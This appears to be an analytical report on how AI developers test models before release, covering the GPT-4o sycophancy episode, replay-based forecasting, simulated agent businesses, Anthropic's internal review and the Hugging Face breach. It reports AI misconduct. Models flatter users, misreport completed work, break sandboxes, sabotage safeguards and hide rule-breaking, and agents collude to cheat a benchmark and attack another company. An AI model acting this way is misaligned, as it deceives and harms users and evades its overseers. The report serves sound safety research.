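OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before the launch. Fixed sets of questions measured maths, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, but also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide. Staff who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave talked with it, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

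The results on the question sets were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this impression. It released the update because users had seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more definite warning. Users in the A/B test preferred the answers of a version called HH inside OpenAI, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees told the journalists that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem.

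| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer can test such changes in parallel, but can discover how they interact only by testing the combined model afterwards.

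After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an "alpha" phase for some models, in which volunteers would try them before launch and give feedback. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

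### More time or a better test

A longer or larger A/B test would probably not have stopped the launch, because the test measured whether people liked the answers and came back, and flattery can improve both results. Even one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been five million people, enough to measure their preferences precisely.

A test for sycophancy could have finished in minutes. After the release, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. A few hundred bad business plans, false beliefs and rash decisions would have made a usable benchmark, with software checking whether the model disagreed. OpenAI could have tested against its own published rules for its models, which had an entire section on sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out (quoted in Fortune, 2025).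 Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Adler later wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests".

A short delay could still have been useful if OpenAI had used it to measure the problem that had made testers uneasy before the launch. Staff could have written a rough set of questions for this in a few days.

Other harms take much longer to appear. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored in April, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. Users had complained about HH right away, but OpenAI kept this milder version in use to avoid losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

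The Times identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. The cases don't show how much any one version contributed. A set of questions could have detected flattery in single answers from either version, but not the effects of months of flattery on a person. Even the four-week chatbot study by OpenAI and MIT would have been too short to measure those effects.

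### How Deployment Simulation works

The authors of a question set have to think of a problem before they can test for it. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes its questions from real users instead:

1. Software picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
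3. The candidate model writes a new reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Grading models then count the failures of each known kind, and the rate becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders measure the rate in real conversations, and OpenAI compares it with the forecast.

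If the graders find 20 failures of some kind in 200,000 new replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The method's error is the forecast divided by the actual rate, or the actual rate divided by the forecast, whichever is larger. An actual rate of either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 would mean an error of 1.5 times.

Steps 1 to 4 are a computing job. If each reply takes one minute and 2,000 run at once, the candidate would write 200,000 replies in 100 minutes. Checking each reply separately for 20 kinds of misbehaviour would take another four million model calls, or about 33 hours at the same pace. Running 20,000 calls at once would cut that to just over three hours.

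A service as large as ChatGPT can collect 200,000 real replies quickly too, but replies from a short period might not be typical. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI measured the actual rates from day 7 to day 21 after release. The conversations it used from the previous model, GPT-5.2, covered more than seven weeks. Users had already had those conversations, so OpenAI could test GPT-5.4 on the same variety without exposing anyone to its replies.

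### Forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out conversations that had attached files, came from business accounts, or came from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search.

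Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. For example, neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 produced any extremist content on those prompts, but in real use the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. The replay predicted an increase.

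However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, the replay was right in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16. A new forecast would probably be right closer to 74% of the time, though large changes do seem easier to predict.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times for the rates themselves. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much the errors varied:

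| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behavior was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. When they removed the effect of those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

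They also compared their forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer for eight. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, which an assumption of no change can never predict.

OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. It then improved the software and registered new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before the team had looked at the results. Comparing the new forecasts with the results is therefore a fair test of accuracy, but OpenAI did not have those exact forecasts when it decided to release the model. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the software too much in the meantime.

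The replay might well have caught the GPT-4o update, since the flattery was common and visible in single replies. In a retrospective run, the automated audit found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But sycophancy is not one of the 20 tracked categories, and the closest category, encouraging emotional reliance, occurred at three times the forecast rate. Auditors would also have needed a fixed standard for flattery, because comparing HH only with the March version would have shown the increase but not how sycophantic the March version already was.

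### Replaying public conversations

External evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older OpenAI models and people who got free access to them and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

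Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that public data was least accurate at predicting agent-related failures, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. By one measure, the errors for these failures were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled contained at most two user messages, and few resembled a long task with software tools.

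Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The researchers are unsure whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

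The public version suits an evaluator with little time for testing. The conversations and graders can be ready before the model arrives, and 100,000 replies would take 50 minutes at the pace in the earlier example. But WildChat, like any public test, can end up in a model's training data.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original task. An untested model with access to the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of earlier tool responses. It can read from network services but not change them.

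OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. A judging model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The replay method later predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase similar to the predicted one when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol. Some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of Sol, which probably made the prediction easier.

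OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less reassuring if Astra behaved well because it suspected a test.

### How often models recognised the replay

In ordinary chat, replayed conversations were hard to distinguish from real ones. When asked to sort conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It recognised nearly all the conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

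The replayed coding tasks were less convincing. Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. Tool errors and unexpected file changes can prompt such suspicions, according to a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that stated suspicions did not cause the difference, but it can't rule out an effect from unstated ones.

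### What old conversations can't show

A replay assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. But a model with new abilities attracts new requests, which the old conversations don't contain. People's habits can also change without new abilities. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Conversations from a year earlier would have contained too few examples of this use.

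The users in a replay also can't react to the new model, because their words are fixed and the test ends after one new reply. If a new model flatters people, some will confide in it more, stay longer and come back more often, as the users of HH did.

Long conversations combine both problems. If the replay starts at a user's thirtieth message, the old model wrote the previous 29 replies, and the candidate may continue in the same tone. The conversation might have gone differently if the candidate had written those replies itself. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, though they call those experiments preliminary. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

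OpenAI's mental health tests partly address this problem by having another model play a user in distress, so the conversation can change in response to the model under test. Graders check every reply. In conversations about self-harm, 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed OpenAI's policy, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4. These figures don't estimate how often real users get a bad reply, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult. The tests also can't measure whether users become lonely or dependent, because the users are simulated.

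Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a failure that occurs once in 200,000 replies would be absent from a sample of that size about 37% of the time, though the sample would contain one on average. With more computing power, developers can replay more conversations and find rarer failures, provided they have enough old conversations. But a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

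### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and expands the group if nothing goes wrong. This avoids several weaknesses of the replay, because real people bring new requests, react to the answers and continue the conversation. But it also exposes these users to any harm the model causes.

Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, a first stage needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and a stage that size would harm three people on average. Releasing the model to 500 million people at once would harm about 5,000. A first stage is much safer than a full release, but developers can't find the problem this way without someone getting hurt.

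The developer must also recognise the harm when it happens. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The A/B test of HH was a small staged release, and it failed because OpenAI measured what users liked. Alpha testers can report what bothers them, but people who volunteer to test software may be less vulnerable than the users most at risk.

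Each stage also has to last as long as the harm takes to develop, however many users it includes. Three one-month stages take three months because the developer uses the result of each to decide whether to start the next.

The stages of GPT-6 Astra's rollout were much shorter after its launch. OpenAI first restricted the model's use inside the company, then let employees use it more widely as a coding agent. At the public launch, OpenAI gave it to some organisations and planned to reach all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI took about that long to notice the flattery in HH, which users had complained about from the start.

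## Behaviour that appears only in long runs

An AI agent can work well for a hundred steps and go badly wrong at the thousandth. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, but many businesses would like agents to work for weeks. Testing several weeks of work takes just as long, unless the testers can simulate the job and skip the waiting. Andon Labs, which ran the vending-machine simulation for Claude Opus 4.6, has tested agents running this kind of business both in real time and in simulation.

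### A real shop and a simulated one

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent searched the web for products, set prices, ordered stock and chatted with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler. The shop's full history was too long for the agent to process at once, so it kept notes.

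*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had already simulated such a business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 for its vending machine. Each action moves a simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A second model, GPT-4o, writes the suppliers' emails. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the time of year. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

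| | Project Vend | Vending-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Five for each of nine models |
| Trading time | About a month | Up to 222 simulated days |
| Real time | About a month | Usually 5 to 10 hours |
| Tokens per run | Not reported | About 25 million |
| Customers | Anthropic employees | A formula |
| Suppliers | Andon Labs staff | GPT-4o |

If the 222-day run took ten hours, simulated time passed more than 500 times as fast as real time.

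Many of the simulated failures began when the agent assumed that goods would arrive by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, and tried to restock too early. A person would have checked again that afternoon, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. Yet Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once.

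The real shop lost money. Its agent passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. It said it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days.

On 31 March, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie, and when employees questioned this, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It went back to normal after inventing a meeting in which someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

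Vending-Bench had already produced much of this pattern, in which an agent forms a false belief, threatens a business partner and appeals to the authorities. It had also produced a recovery, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business for hundreds of messages, then noticed that its goods had arrived and resumed selling. Bad pricing appeared in both the simulation and the real run. But the simulation couldn't reproduce the discounts, because it modelled customers with a formula and they never asked for one. The two tests also used different models, and a single real run can't show how common any of these failures were.

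Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on the agent's instructions and tools. Andon Labs later gave the agent better tools, which made it more reliable. Anthropic reported on a second phase in a December 2025 follow-up, also called *Project Vend*. Improving an agent this way is a form of elicitation. Each round of improvement takes perhaps a month in a real shop and less than a day in a simulation.

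### What a simulation can speed up

A simulation removes the wait for deliveries, customers and the next morning, but the agent still has to take its steps in order. The 2,000 messages took five to ten hours, an average of 9 to 18 seconds each.

More computers wouldn't shorten a run, but they would allow more runs at once, which is useful because results varied widely even for the same model. Five runs without a breakdown rule out only breakdown rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. With enough computing power, 300 runs could finish in the same ten hours and, if none broke down, rule out rates above about 1%. Anthropic would need 300 shops to rule out the same rates in a month.

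*AutoVend* (2026), a more recent benchmark of vending businesses, mentions that Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and that several agents compete in its Arena version. The longest run in the original simulation used about nine messages per simulated day. At that rate, a year would take about 3,300 messages, or 8 to 16 hours. An agent that does more each day would take longer, so the number of steps is a better measure of the test's length than the number of simulated days.

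Simulated people respond quickly, but only in ways the designers have allowed for. A formula for snack sales, for example, is unlikely to include a sudden demand for tungsten cubes. But a simulation can test an agent in situations where, outside the simulation, it might cheat real people. According to Anthropic, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than Claude Opus 4.6 in a competitive simulation by Andon Labs when told to pursue only a given goal.

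Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that agents break down because their memory is full. Testers therefore have little reason to expect that they can skip to the breakdown by filling an agent's memory with old text at the start. The agents in the study could see the latest 30,000 tokens of their history. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its history reached that limit, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

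Another shortcut is to write the first part of the history for the model. Outside evaluators did this with Mythos Preview, starting it partway through tasks in which it appeared to have already sabotaged its safeguards. It continued the sabotage more than twice as often as earlier models. This short test gives a useful warning, but it doesn't show how often the model would have started the sabotage on its own. Similarly, testers can give a model a month of notes written by another agent, but the model might have recorded different things and made different mistakes.

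Testers need long runs to find unfamiliar failures, but once they know about a failure, they can often check for it quickly. To test for the delivery mistake, they need only a supplier's email, an empty storeroom and one simulated morning.

### Reviews before a model's first use inside the company

A developer's staff usually start using a model before the public does, which is called internal deployment. An agent with access to the company's code and servers can do damage at that point. Anthropic used to let staff use a new version as soon as its tests during training looked good enough. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before employees could use the model as an agent in internal tools.

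During those 24 hours, only a small group had access. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They ran a large automated audit, checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They also replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding agents in part of a day.

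The review found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and the team recommended going ahead. But the review also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. The model also misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

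The worst behaviour appeared later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed the model's training in response.

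Some of these failures were too rare for a one-day review. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million sessions without a cover-up. If each session lasted an hour, testers would need to run 125,000 at a time to finish in 24 hours. If each lasted two days, testers couldn't finish in 24 hours however many they ran at once.

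Attempts to get around restrictions were more common, at up to one in 10,000 of the model's responses. Testers could collect 30,000 responses in a day, so creating the conditions for these attempts was a bigger obstacle than collecting enough responses. Anthropic's automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions on networked computers, and the small group of testers gave the model a narrower range of work than the whole staff later did. Anthropic also says the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

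A longer review would have eased the time pressure, but the auditor would still have needed better tools. Anthropic intends to repeat the review for later models, with more tests in the software its agents actually use and a rehearsal on an earlier version to fix technical problems. The rehearsal would leave less work for the 24-hour review. Letting more people use the model would have made the test more varied, but it would also have exposed the company to the risk the review was meant to control.

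When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described a similar step, a "blocking alignment evaluation" that a model has to undergo before staff can use it. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't say how long the evaluation takes.

Developers may want to use a new model within days of starting to train it. OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August, and four days later work with it on a famous mathematics problem was under way. That work eventually used 10,000 agents at once and was finished by 5 September, while the model was still training and improving. A month-long review would have delayed the work by a month, and its results would have described a checkpoint that OpenAI had long since replaced.

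### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment. Instead, they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

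| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to an evaluation but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected service and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
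| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Some of the agents coordinating the work ran for days, until a large group of runs ended early on 12 July. The break-in began about two and a half days after agents set up the new board, and OpenAI's investigation began eight days after that. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

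Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes another such case. The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, it announced that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the benchmark's scoring software. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI models do much of the reading, and these models were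 often unreliable.

OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its environment and join the message board. OpenAI had given some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. Task difficulty also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

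Even so, a much shorter test could have given a clear warning. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. Within four hours, they had found a general way to cheat on the benchmark, according to Greenblatt (2026). If OpenAI had stopped every run after 24 hours and examined the transcripts, it would have found forbidden communication and organised cheating, though not yet an attack on another company.

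But someone had to be monitoring the runs. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff also had to act on warning signs, and OpenAI already had some in May and June. Its new rules tell responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Pausing would probably have done more to prevent the attack than another week of testing.

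A short test of a single agent would have missed the collaboration. The message board was already busy when OpenAI launched the agents of 10 and 11 July. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. One agent hesitated because the attack was outside its task, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. To reproduce this in a short test, testers would have to put the agent in a group of agents that were already misbehaving.

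OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model will go beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards in the customer versions, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. At Sol's rate, five runs would miss the behaviour only 4% of the time. So if someone had thought of the test before OpenAI published Sol's system card on 9 July, the company could have found this tendency in very few runs.

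Sol would probably have behaved much better with customers than it did in this test. In a related test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make this kind of misbehaviour more than 100 times rarer. Astra's result is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had stepped up training against the behaviours seen in July and the model may also have recognised the trap. The test is good evidence about this particular failure, but much weaker evidence about what Astra might do in a long run that goes wrong in some new way.

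### METR's assessment of four companies

Tests before a public release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on internal models too. METR has instead tried assessing a whole company at a chosen time, whether or not it is about to release anything.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one.

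METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

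The July incident doesn't quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. But it supports METR's judgement that agents inside a company might act without permission and go unnoticed for a while. METR reached that judgement without having to predict which model would misbehave or on which task.

An assessment like this gives evaluators more time than a test tied to a release, because the company isn't waiting for the result to launch a model. They can use that time to study how the company monitors its agents as well as how one model behaves. They can also include models that the public will never use. Anthropic, for instance, first let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, during METR's window and well before the model's system card appeared in April.

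The main disadvantage is delay. METR published its report nine weeks after the window closed, and the research model behind the July attack began training in May or June, too late to be included. METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026. Suppose it ran one every six months on the same schedule. If a company started using a model just after one window closed, about five months would pass before the next window opened, and another three before the public report. The company might learn of a problem sooner from METR's private report, but by then the model could have been running on its systems for months.

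A periodic assessment also has no natural point at which it can block a model, whereas a review before internal use can block one even if it lasts only a day. A company may feel less pressure to fix what the assessors find if there is no launch to delay.

METR had more freedom than in some earlier work because the companies had no right to approve the public report. But they could remove confidential details about themselves, and any of them could have left the project without METR saying so, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its assessment, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

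Companies can use their periodic reports to take account of evidence that no test of a new model would produce. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

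## The testing windows that system cards report

METR had a month for its assessment of the four companies. Evaluators who test a single model before its release usually have less. Since September 2024, every evaluator in the table below has had between three days and about three weeks.

Most of the figures come from a list by miclchen that ends with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The list quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, but an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and miclchen only spot-checked and corrected it, so some rows may contain mistakes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, has published the longest period of access that some companies gave any outside evaluator in 2025. The newest window comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

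| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated window | Type of test | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began in August 2022; length of access not given | Red teaming | System card |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Tests without access to the model's internals | Technical report |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | Early March to late June, about ten weeks of it before release | Red teaming | System card |
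| o1-mini and o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | Agent tasks | METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | Agent tasks | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Agent tasks | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Agent tasks | System card; METR's report |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed groups | Longest access over three weeks, at most five | Cybersecurity, weapons, autonomy, risks to society | Future of Life Institute |
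| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed groups | Longest access over five weeks | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, starting four weeks before release | Agent tasks, review of reasoning | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access from 22 September | Misalignment | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Agent tasks | METR's report |
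| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | Misalignment; biology | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | Sabotage; not stated | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Biology | System card |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private organisations | More than a month, from 3 June | Jailbreaks | System card |
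| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Deception and sabotage | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days, from 26 October to 13 November | Biology and safeguards | SecureBio |

### Days of access and days of work

Evaluators can have access to a model for longer than they spend working on it. For example, AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its release, but Stein and colleagues later reported that AISI and Apollo had less than a week for evaluation. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". Most of the windows also include weekends. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, included six weekdays.

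The system card for o3 reports that METR had 15 days, while METR's report puts it at three weeks. Both figures could be right, since three weeks contain 15 working days. The figures for GPT-5 also differ. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release, but the Future of Life Institute lists the longest continuous access to that model as more than two weeks and at most three. OpenAI may have counted only the evaluation itself, which took about three weeks, or METR's access may have been interrupted.

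How much evaluators can test in a given window also depends on their access to the model. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI gave it high-volume access and a view of the model's written reasoning for only two of them. Google's outside evaluators could send Gemini 2.5 Pro more requests than ordinary customers could, but still had limits per minute or per day. If 1,000 agent runs each make 180 requests, a limit of 100 requests a minute makes the test take at least 30 hours, however many computers the evaluator has. The developer could save most of that time by raising the limit.

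Evaluators may also test a different version of the model from the one released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and Apollo tested what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version of GPT-6 Astra. Even variants that share a checkpoint can behave very differently. SecureBio tested several such variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, and on one test of dangerous requests, an early variant refused 2% of the requests and a later one refused all of them.

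The table also leaves out evaluations whose length nobody published. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports results from SecureBio, the security company Irregular and four private red-teaming organisations, but doesn't say how long any of them had. For Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing. The unpublished windows could be longer or shorter than those in the table. A developer that allowed only two days has a reason to withhold the figure, but a developer might also omit it because nobody asked.

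A long window isn't good evidence of thorough testing either. xAI reported the longest access in the institute's survey, over five weeks for Grok 4, but named no evaluators, so readers can't tell whether a large team worked for five weeks or one person tested the model occasionally. Readers can learn more about Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI published what Apollo tested, what it found and how much weight it gave the results.

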